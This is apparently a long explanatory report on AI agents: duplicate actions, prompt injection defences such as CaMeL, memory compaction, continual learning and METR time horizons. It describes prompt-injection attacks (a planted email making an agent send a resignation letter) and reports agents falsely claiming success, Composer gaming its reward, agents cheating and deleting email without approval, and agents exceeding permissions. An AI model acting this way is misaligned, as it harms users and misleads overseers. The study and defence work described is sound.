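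Models handle ordinary tool use far better than they did in 2024. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, the best model completed about 12% of tasks in April 2024, while people completed about 72%. OpenAI's first computer-using agent reached 38% in January 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61% that September, and GPT-5.4 reached 75% in March 2026. The benchmark's maintainers corrected many tasks in 2025, so the first and last scores are only roughly comparable. In Li's tests of September 2026, six recent models each completed all 12 short workflows, such as billing several customers and notifying the finance team, as long as every tool worked.

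### Actions that happen twice

Tools don't always work. Suppose the agent requests a $40 refund and the connection times out. The request may never have reached the payment company. The refund may have gone through, and only the reply was lost. Or the request may be waiting in a queue and go through in ten minutes. The agent gets the same error message in all three cases. If it tries again, the customer may get $80, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing.

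Li tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and recorded every action that took effect. When the request went through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs. Checking didn't help when the request was still on its way, and the same six models caused a duplicate in 56% of those runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs. In nine out of ten runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

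Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the case where the request is still on its way. Suppose the request has vanished in one scenario and will go through in ten minutes in another. Until then, every check gives the same result in both. An agent that always finishes the job within five minutes in the first scenario must send a second request. It has the same information in the second scenario, so it sends one there too, and the customer gets two refunds. The argument also applies to a person at a keyboard, so this is a general limit of computation rather than one specific to language models.

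Engineers solved this problem for ordinary software long ago by changing the service. The program attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to each request. The service acts only once on each key and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4% with the same models. Keys also worked better than waiting. With delays of up to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking avoided duplicates in 84% of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes on average, while keys avoided them in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half.

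The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key when they retried. Wang, Wen and colleagues explain that agents are prone to this because a model retries by writing a new request, which may differ from the first, whereas ordinary software resends the identical one.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of workflows under normal conditions. When a reply was lost, they recovered in only 21% of the cases that they could otherwise complete. The recovery method in these runs resent every failed request, so the 21% is weak evidence of whether the models would have checked first, and it need not contradict Li's 0.5%. Li also found that automatic resending did harm, cutting the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. Attaching keys raised recovery only to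 33%, because most services ignored them. Once every service honoured the keys, recovery rose to 97%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 12 test workflows, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

Changes that stop halfway are harder to repair. Sah and colleagues interrupted four workflows in the middle of a change, and resending the request never worked, with or without keys. Checking before resending worked for only one of the four, a cloud deployment. In another, the interruption left a lock file that blocked later attempts, and the recovery method could not remove it.

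Other actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Agents don't seem to take more care over these. In Li's tests, they repeated an irreversible action without checking 9.6% of the time and a reversible one 6.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state doesn't unsend the email, and the restored agent may send it again.

Most of the remedies need no better model, though some need the cooperation of whoever runs the service.

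| Error | Remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument of the wrong type | Check the request before sending it | Harness developer |
| Order number of another customer | Compare the order with the customer's account | Harness developer or service |
| Repeat after a lost reply | Stop automatic resending, and check first | Harness developer |
| Repeat while the request is still on its way | Accept keys, and reuse the same key for each retry | Service and harness developer |
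| Change that stopped halfway | Provide tools to inspect and repair it | Service |
| Action that can't be undone | Require approval, or delay it so the user can cancel | Harness developer |
| Misread output or request | Better training, or a check that uses other evidence | Model developer, partly harness developer |

A safeguard can also backfire. Li wrote a program of fewer than 200 lines that checked before any retry and told the model about the check. GPT-6 Sol then asked a person for help less often, and its rate of duplicates rose from 50% to 71% when requests were still in transit. But the program raised the share of fully correct runs from 59% to 76% for the weakest of the four models tested with it.

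### Why instructions and data get mixed up

In a prompt injection, the tool works correctly but returns text that somebody wrote to mislead the agent. The harness puts the user's request, the tool descriptions and a stranger's email into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and only training makes the model give more weight to some parts than others.

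Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which a visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation. He writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He advises them to limit the damage an attack can do, and to avoid using language models where they can't accept the remaining risk.

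The same month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. OpenAI still expected to make attacks much harder and more expensive.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, classes the failure to separate instructions from data as architectural. This failure is the best candidate for an architectural limit in tool use. A designer could add a signal marking where each token came from, but the network would still have to learn to act on it. The architecture therefore explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions. It doesn't determine how often the model obeys them, and training has made that much less frequent.

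### How often attacks still succeed

In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in one of Anthropic's tests. Attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% when Anthropic added safeguards.

Claude Opus 5, a later model, did much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which it operated a browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, which gives attackers 15 attempts, their success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In OpenAI's version of the Gray Swan test, the rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI may not have used the same attacks or safeguards, so these figures are a better guide to each company's progress than to which company is ahead. Both have since released newer models.

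OpenAI also tests its models against GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. With GPT-6 Astra, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one in 480 still succeeded. If each attack independently had that chance of success, someone who sent 1,000 would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones, but being able to keep trying still gives an attacker a large advantage.

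These scores also depend on the attacker. In OpenAI's tests on an older model, GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so the 99.79% partly reflects that training. The Gray Swan result is therefore more informative about new attackers.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Developers can also design the harness so that it doesn't matter much whether the model is fooled. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program, as explained in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on CaMeL.

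Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to pay the invoice in the courier company's latest email. The first model, the planner, receives only this request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. The second model reads the email and supplies the two values, but cannot use tools. The ordinary program, called the interpreter, runs each step and records where every value came from. Before making the payment, it checks a prewritten rule, such as one that allows payments only to accounts on the shop's own list.

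If the email contains a planted instruction, the second model may return a criminal's account number. But the email can't add a step to the planner's program, and the rule blocks the payment. The protection depends on the rules, though. If no rule covers the amount, an attacker could still make the shop overpay the right company.

In Debenedetti and colleagues' own tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that its rules blocked every attack but sharply reduced the number of completed tasks. With the rules turned off, 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded against one model. The same paper reports that another design, Randori, achieved near-perfect security without the drop in completed tasks. The defence in *Bounded Agents*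 (2026), which also enforces permissions outside the model, lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person available to approve some actions.

One drawback of CaMeL is that its planner writes its program before it has seen any tool output, so it needs a description of the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats providing one as a modest, one-time job of documenting the tools.

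Planning in advance is much harder when the right steps depend on what the agent reads, as in the repair of the shop's delivery-date function. If the owner says "do what the courier's email asks", the task itself requires untrusted text to determine what the agent does. CaMeL's designers do not count such requests among the attacks it is meant to stop, and *The LLMbda Calculus* regards them as a limit of the whole approach, not of one design.

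Agents that operate a computer through its screen face the same difficulty, because each click depends on what the screen shows after the previous one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to this work, but some attacks that changed what the agent saw still succeeded, and broader checks made the agent less useful. CaMeL therefore makes prompt injection an engineering problem when somebody can plan the steps in advance. In open-ended work, security still depends heavily on the model's own resistance to injected instructions.

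### Agents that read email and spend money

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Dots work without waiting for a request and can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. They have access to private information and can send it elsewhere. They also read messages from strangers, so an attacker may need only the user's email address to reach them.

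In a successful test attack in 2025, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a simulated user's inbox. When the user later asked the company's browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

Dots have done much better so far. OpenAI gave them 100 simulated inboxes with 500 emails each, and none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. But with only 100 inboxes, the true share of inboxes in which an attack would succeed could still be about 3%. Human testers did find weaknesses, but exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. OpenAI launched dots while it was still working on some of these weaknesses.

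An agent can also misspend money when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI built office tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files to confuse its models, and counted how often they made a transaction the user hadn't authorized.

| Model | Without a confirmation policy | With a confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The confirmation policy is a set of written instructions about when to stop and ask the user. Adding it to the older model helped almost as much as switching to the newer one. But a model can still misread or fail to follow the policy, as the remaining 4.3% shows, so the policy can't replace a payment tool that enforces approval.

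Agents that run for a long time may also carry permission from one task into the next. In another test, OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks whose limits changed. Dots went moderately beyond their permission in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. For example, they moved information between unrelated tasks or edited a shared document. OpenAI saw no severe violations.

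OpenAI now advises developers to design agents so that even a successful attack can do only limited damage. David C passes on the rule that an agent reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. Under this rule, an agent that had just opened a stranger's email could not pay anyone or forward private files. It also could not pay a genuine invoice from a new supplier until the user approved it, so the user would still have to do part of the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

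## Memory, and learning on the job

A shop owner who approves a new supplier's invoice expects an employee to remember the approval next month. An agent remembers it only if the harness saved it, because working on a task doesn't change the model's weights.

A larger context window doesn't give an agent lasting memory. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can have a huge context window and still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. An agent with a small window can also get through a very long task if its harness regularly shortens the history.

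### Accuracy falls as the context fills

Models also use long texts less well than short ones. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports results on LongBench, a benchmark of long documents, for Jev, a model that chooses from a restricted set of outputs instead of writing freely. Jev was right 93.5% of the time when the text had 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% of the time at around 20,000. The short and long texts came with different questions, so part of the drop may be due to harder questions.

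Another benchmark, BABILong, gives a cleaner comparison because researchers can add any amount of irrelevant text around the sentence that contains the answer. All three models became less accurate as the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They did worst when the sentence was near the middle.

*LEAPS* (2026) reports tests of 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, about half the length many models now accept. Some models that were equally good at finding a fact in a long text differed on harder tests. Accuracy fell as the text got longer when models had to keep track of something that changed or learn a pattern from examples, and an agent on its thirtieth attempt at a repair has to do both.

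Some of this decline probably comes from training. In the *LEAPS* tests, models that had been through the later stages of training often did worse than the pretrained models they came from. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel quotes Amodei of Anthropic on another possible reason. A model's performance may degrade if its developer trains it on short contexts and customers then use it on long ones.

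### Summaries, notes and helpers

When the context window fills up, coding agents usually compact it into a summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's compaction instruction, which asks the model for a concise "handoff summary" covering progress, decisions, constraints, the user's preferences and the remaining steps. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that the model has to guess what it will need later. Rewriting can also change the meaning, so that a tentative idea reads like a settled decision.

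Compaction does little harm on some tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents work on long projects, such as reproducing a research paper, and triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same wherever compaction happened, and GPT-5.4 did no worse after 16 or more summaries. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at reproducing research papers with the earliest compaction, and about 0.60 when compaction happened later.

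The agent has less to remember in these projects because its code and results stay on disk, where it can reread them. Salle and colleagues contrast them with two tests of a summarizing agent built on GPT-5. It scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input, which is more than a short summary can keep.

A harness can save the full conversation to a file before summarizing it, so nothing is permanently lost. Salle and colleagues found that this worked no better than an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One likely explanation, given in *Wait...what was I doing?*, is that an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to look for it.

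Other harnesses keep searchable notes from many tasks and retrieve the ones that most resemble the current task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ActiveMem* that an agent booking a flight may retrieve steps for booking a hotel, and that separate notes lose the order in which steps have to happen. A harness can preserve that order by saving whole procedures, which Zhang and colleagues call skills, with their sequence of tool calls and checks. But somebody has to notice when a saved procedure goes out of date. Simple memory add-ons didn't help the agents that Khanal and colleagues tested on long tasks.

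An agent can also give parts of the work to helper agents, each with an empty context window, and read only their reports. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a system that divides documents of up to 320,000 tokens among agents limited to 8,000 tokens each. When asked to find the most common words in a document, the system lost information in combining the results and did worse on longer documents. For example, if each helper reports only the five most common words in its part, a word that ranks sixth in every part never appears in a report, even if it is the most common word overall.

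In a related method, called a recursive language model, the harness stores the long text outside the context window. The model writes code to search the text or split it, then calls itself on the pieces. Salle and colleagues note that with GPT-5 this did better than summarizing. It works because a task can have a long input without the model ever having a long context, as *You don't need long context* (2026) explains. But the model reads only what its code selects, so a search for "courier" would miss a paragraph about "the delivery firm".

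### When a summary drops a safety instruction

Losing an instruction can be worse than losing a fact, because the agent may get no error message when it breaks the rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), after reports that an agent had deleted a user's email. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarized it, and a scripted user told the agent to continue without approving any deletions.

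Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. When the user repeated the instruction right after the summary, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions. So the missing instruction explains many of the deletions, but the agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it still had it.

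In a broader test of several ways to shorten the context, only 17% of such instructions survived on average. Most of the summarizing models were small, though, and the researchers had assembled many of the histories from unrelated conversations. Salle and colleagues found much less loss in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries kept 81% of users' instructions. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The shop owner's remark that nobody should touch the courier code is of the last kind.

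Repeated summaries make this worse, because each new one builds on a summary that may already lack the rule. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. An average of 0.9 rules were missing after the first summary, 1.9 after the tenth and nearly 2.7 after the thirtieth, even though the harness's prompt explicitly requested constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.7 rules on average, while Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.5. The agents started cheating before the first summary, so the missing rules didn't explain why they started.

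This is an engineering problem with a fairly simple fix. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the user's standing instructions and attach them to every summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived, and the model followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. A tool that requires approval is still safer for deleting email or paying suppliers.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

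Notes and summaries can preserve facts and instructions, but Patel thinks much of what an employee learns is hard to write down. In a Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, he argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, not because of raw intelligence. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten, and they didn't improve with his feedback as his human editors had.

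He compares this to teaching the saxophone. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before playing for the first time. Patel thinks no notes would let a beginner play well, because the skill has to develop through practice. Even in programming, where written notes work best, he found that Claude Code would undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

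He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn a white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Sutskever later agreed that the lack of this ability was a major obstacle, while Amodei publicly disagreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that learning on the job matters but doubted that it was the main obstacle in most work. He thought agents in mid-2025 usually failed at programming because they got confused or were bad at acting on their own. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, might fix Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody offered it in an easy-to-use form. Patel's evidence came mostly from one small business and the models of 2025,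 so it can't show how often learning is the main obstacle elsewhere.

Patel still holds part of the argument. In November 2026 he said that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that it is a mistake to assume GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he has changed his mind about how long the obstacle will last. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast blog that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He now forecasts that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, which leaves much less time.

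### Why it is hard to keep changing the weights

The obvious way to make learning last is to keep training the model on its own work. But a model uses the same weights for many abilities, so training on new work can damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

The gradient of an error is a list of numbers that shows how the error would change if each weight increased slightly. To reduce the error on a new example, a training step subtracts a small multiple, η, of that example's gradient, gₙ, from the weights. If gₒ is the gradient for an old task, the error on the old task changes by about:

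−η (gₙ · gₒ)

The dot product gₙ · gₒ multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. If it is positive, the old task improves too, and if it is negative, the old task gets worse. Ordinary training mixes old and new examples, so later steps can repair the damage, but this doesn't happen when a model trains only on this week's work.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said that catastrophic forgetting appears after hundreds of small updates, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the debate. Reinforcement learning preserves old skills better because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Sutton, whose new company is trying to build agents that learn continuously, calls the forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's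 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Another difficulty is that one job supplies few examples. A person may need only one reminder that couriers work on Saturdays, but a single training step on that sentence may not change what a model does. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a small model on a passage raised its accuracy on questions about the passage, asked without the text, from 32.7% to only 33.5%. Accuracy reached 47% when the model had learned to write its own study material from the passage and then trained on that material. But the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

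A model that keeps changing is also hard to test for safety. Developers now test a model before releasing it, but one that changes every day may behave differently a week later. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel also worries that users could teach a shared model a hidden malicious behaviour. A successful prompt injection might then affect many later sessions instead of one. He suggests that any government inspections of AI companies should happen monthly or quarterly rather than before each release.

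Personal weights would be expensive as well. Chips work efficiently when thousands of conversations use the same weights at once. Patel estimates that running a separate full set of weights for one user could be more than 100 times less efficient. A large company could generate enough work to run its own weights efficiently, but a small shop couldn't, unless its changes fitted into a small add-on to a shared model.

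### Systems that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, already updates models from live use. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. Cursor reported that one version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later applied the method to its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. It then deploys the new version if it shows no serious decline on the company's tests. When Cursor compared versions on real users, the updated agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

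Composer also learned to game its reward. At first Cursor discarded conversations with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a low reward. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers corrected both faults, but the second could have been hard to notice, since asking questions is often the right thing to do.

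Cursor's results show that a company can update a deployed model several times a day without ruining it, but not that a model can learn one person's job. Composer learns habits that help across a very large number of conversations, so the shop's courier schedule would barely affect an update. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organizations.

On-policy self-distillation is an attempt to learn from much less experience. Suppose an agent has a full week of work with the shop in its context window. A second copy of the model, without that history, attempts a repair. For each token the second copy writes, a training program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token and adjusts the second copy to be more like the first. If the first copy would check the courier schedule before changing the function, the second becomes more likely to do so too.

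This needs no test or human score, and it gives feedback on every token instead of once per task. But it can only pass on what the experienced copy has already worked out. According to O'Neill, on-policy distillation also leads to catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates.

Patel describes a more speculative idea he calls dreaming, in which the model builds a simulation of its job and practises there. The game-playing program EfficientZero does something similar. It simulates dozens of games for every step it really plays, so after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game it would probably beat a human beginner. Simulating the shop's customers and couriers would be far harder.

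Wu and colleagues' tests allow a rough comparison between notes and changes to the weights. A model with 3 billion weights solved 19% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Three methods that retrieve notes raised this to 33–41%, and reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 55%. Wu and colleagues' own system reached 73% without changing the model. It trains a small separate network to organize memories and supply them to the model as numbers instead of words. This result supports Patel's claim that text loses something, but it also suggests that lasting memory doesn't have to go into the main weights, where it could overwrite other skills. Much larger models may make better use of written notes.

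### Whether agents need to learn this way

Nathan Lambert thinks Patel is wrong about what is needed. He argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that continual learning doesn't matter for the present course of AI, and that larger systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". A strong enough model could read six months of messages, files and corrections at the start of each day. It would behave like an employee with six months' experience, even though its weights had never changed.

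Memory is one practical obstacle. Patel cites Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, which stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context. If a month of full-time thought is about a million tokens, as Aschenbrenner estimated, six months would need almost two terabytes for each worker. Newer designs can store much less per token, so the obstacle is cost rather than a fixed limit. The decline in accuracy on long texts is a more serious problem for Lambert's argument, and developers would have to reduce it greatly.

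Another option is frequent retraining. Kokotajlo replied to Patel's 2025 essay that developers could fine-tune a model on recent work every week, and eventually every day, then replace this makeshift method with a better one. Cursor has shown that this kind of retraining works well for lessons that many users share. It works less well for one company's private habits, because examples are few and the company may not want its information in a model that competitors use.

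A trial in a real job would tell us more than another benchmark. For six months, an employer could give the same kind of work to a new employee and to two agents built on the same model. One agent would keep notes and a long context, and the other would also update its weights. The employer would count the corrections each needed every month and test whether the agents still did their earlier work well. If the agent with notes improved as quickly as the employee, Lambert would be right. If it stopped improving while the other agent kept improving, that would support Patel.

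None of the tests described here follows an agent through one job for months. In June 2026 Patel sketched how continual learning might work by the end of 2027. An agent would work beside someone for a full week, and if the person approved of the result, training would transfer what the agent had learned into its weights.

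## How scaling turns into longer tasks

An agent that forgets its job overnight can still be useful if it can finish a long task in one run. Developers can lengthen the tasks it can finish in four main ways: using more computation in pretraining, using more in reinforcement learning, letting the agent use more on each task (test-time compute), or finding better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation. Between early 2025 and late 2026, the length of programming tasks that the best agents could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about an hour of skilled human work to more than three working days. How long this growth lasts depends partly on which of the four produced it.

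### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. Skilled people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean would be.

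| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

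Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR launches six runs of each and has people review any run that may have cheated. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the task's length in human time and p is the agent's chance of success, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds. The number α measures the agent's ability, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, which gives the time horizon:

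t = 2^(α/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. The curve only describes the results, whereas Ord's half-life model assumed that an agent fails at a constant rate.

Steady progress can also look explosive under this formula, because α is in the exponent. If an agent's α rises by the same amount every year, its horizon multiplies by the same factor every year. If each tenfold increase in computation adds a fixed amount to α, companies have to keep multiplying their computation to sustain that growth.

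### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, though METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024.

The test soon became too easy for the models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even on the larger set. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and METR now finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

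Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than METR's figure, and the two measurements come from different sets of tasks, so even the current rate is uncertain.

If horizons double every D months, the time to reach a horizon of T hours is:

D × log₂(T / 27)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000. The table's starting point is November 2026. The 80% rows are based on the assumption that 80% horizons are still one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. This may be optimistic, because METR measured a larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6.

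| Horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| One month, 80% success | 5.0 | 18 months (May 2028) | 35 months (October 2029) |
| One year, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |
| One year, 80% success | 8.5 | 31 months (June 2029) | 60 months (November 2031) |

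In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected AI agents to reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Models have improved so much since then that they would reach it in June 2028 even if the horizon went back to growing at its old pace. A slowdown would delay a one-year horizon much more, by 21 months.

A one-month horizon would mean less than it seems to. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who don't know the project, so a 167-hour task is one that would take a new hire or an outside contractor a month. The task also has to be a single piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. The tasks have checkable answers, and agents do considerably worse on work that calls for judgment.

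### How far to trust the measurement

The human times are less exact than they look. METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes people, and it had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks in the January set, so it used an expert's estimate for those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

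An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the dates but doesn't change the growth rate. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts them by about four months. Kwa and colleagues found a bigger difference in repairs to METR's own code, which took contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held for the new tasks, a 27-hour task would take an experienced insider 1.5 to 5.5 hours, and the dates in a table based on insiders' times would be 8 to 15 months later.

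ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reports.

Another assumption is that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October with METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a curve whose slope could vary, and it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight line did. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

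*BRIDGE* (2026) reports that a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time explains 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks. This is compatible with Nguyen and Fithian's argument. They agree that human time predicts difficulty well overall, but a line can fit well from one second to many hours and still be wrong over a short stretch in the middle.

Their result matters more for past models than for current ones, because the best models passed the flat stretch in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to hours, the rescaled graph was almost identical to METR's. So the models' steady improvement on these tasks is better established than the specific number of hours. The extrapolation is less secure, because nobody knows what the curve looks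 like for tasks of 200 or 2,000 hours. If it flattens again, horizons could rise quickly without much real progress, and if it steepens, they could stop growing while the models kept improving.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes what people infer from the trend. Researchers and investors repost the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, an inference METR itself rejects. METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In its 2025 comparison, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but with very different horizons.

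In some fields a time horizon may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that how long a video-understanding task takes a person was a poor predictor of whether models succeed at it. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a two-hour task is no harder for an agent than a ten-minute one, a rising horizon is little help in predicting which jobs the agent can do. Though the graph is good evidence of rapid progress in software, we can therefore infer little from it about office work in general.

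### Returns to pretraining

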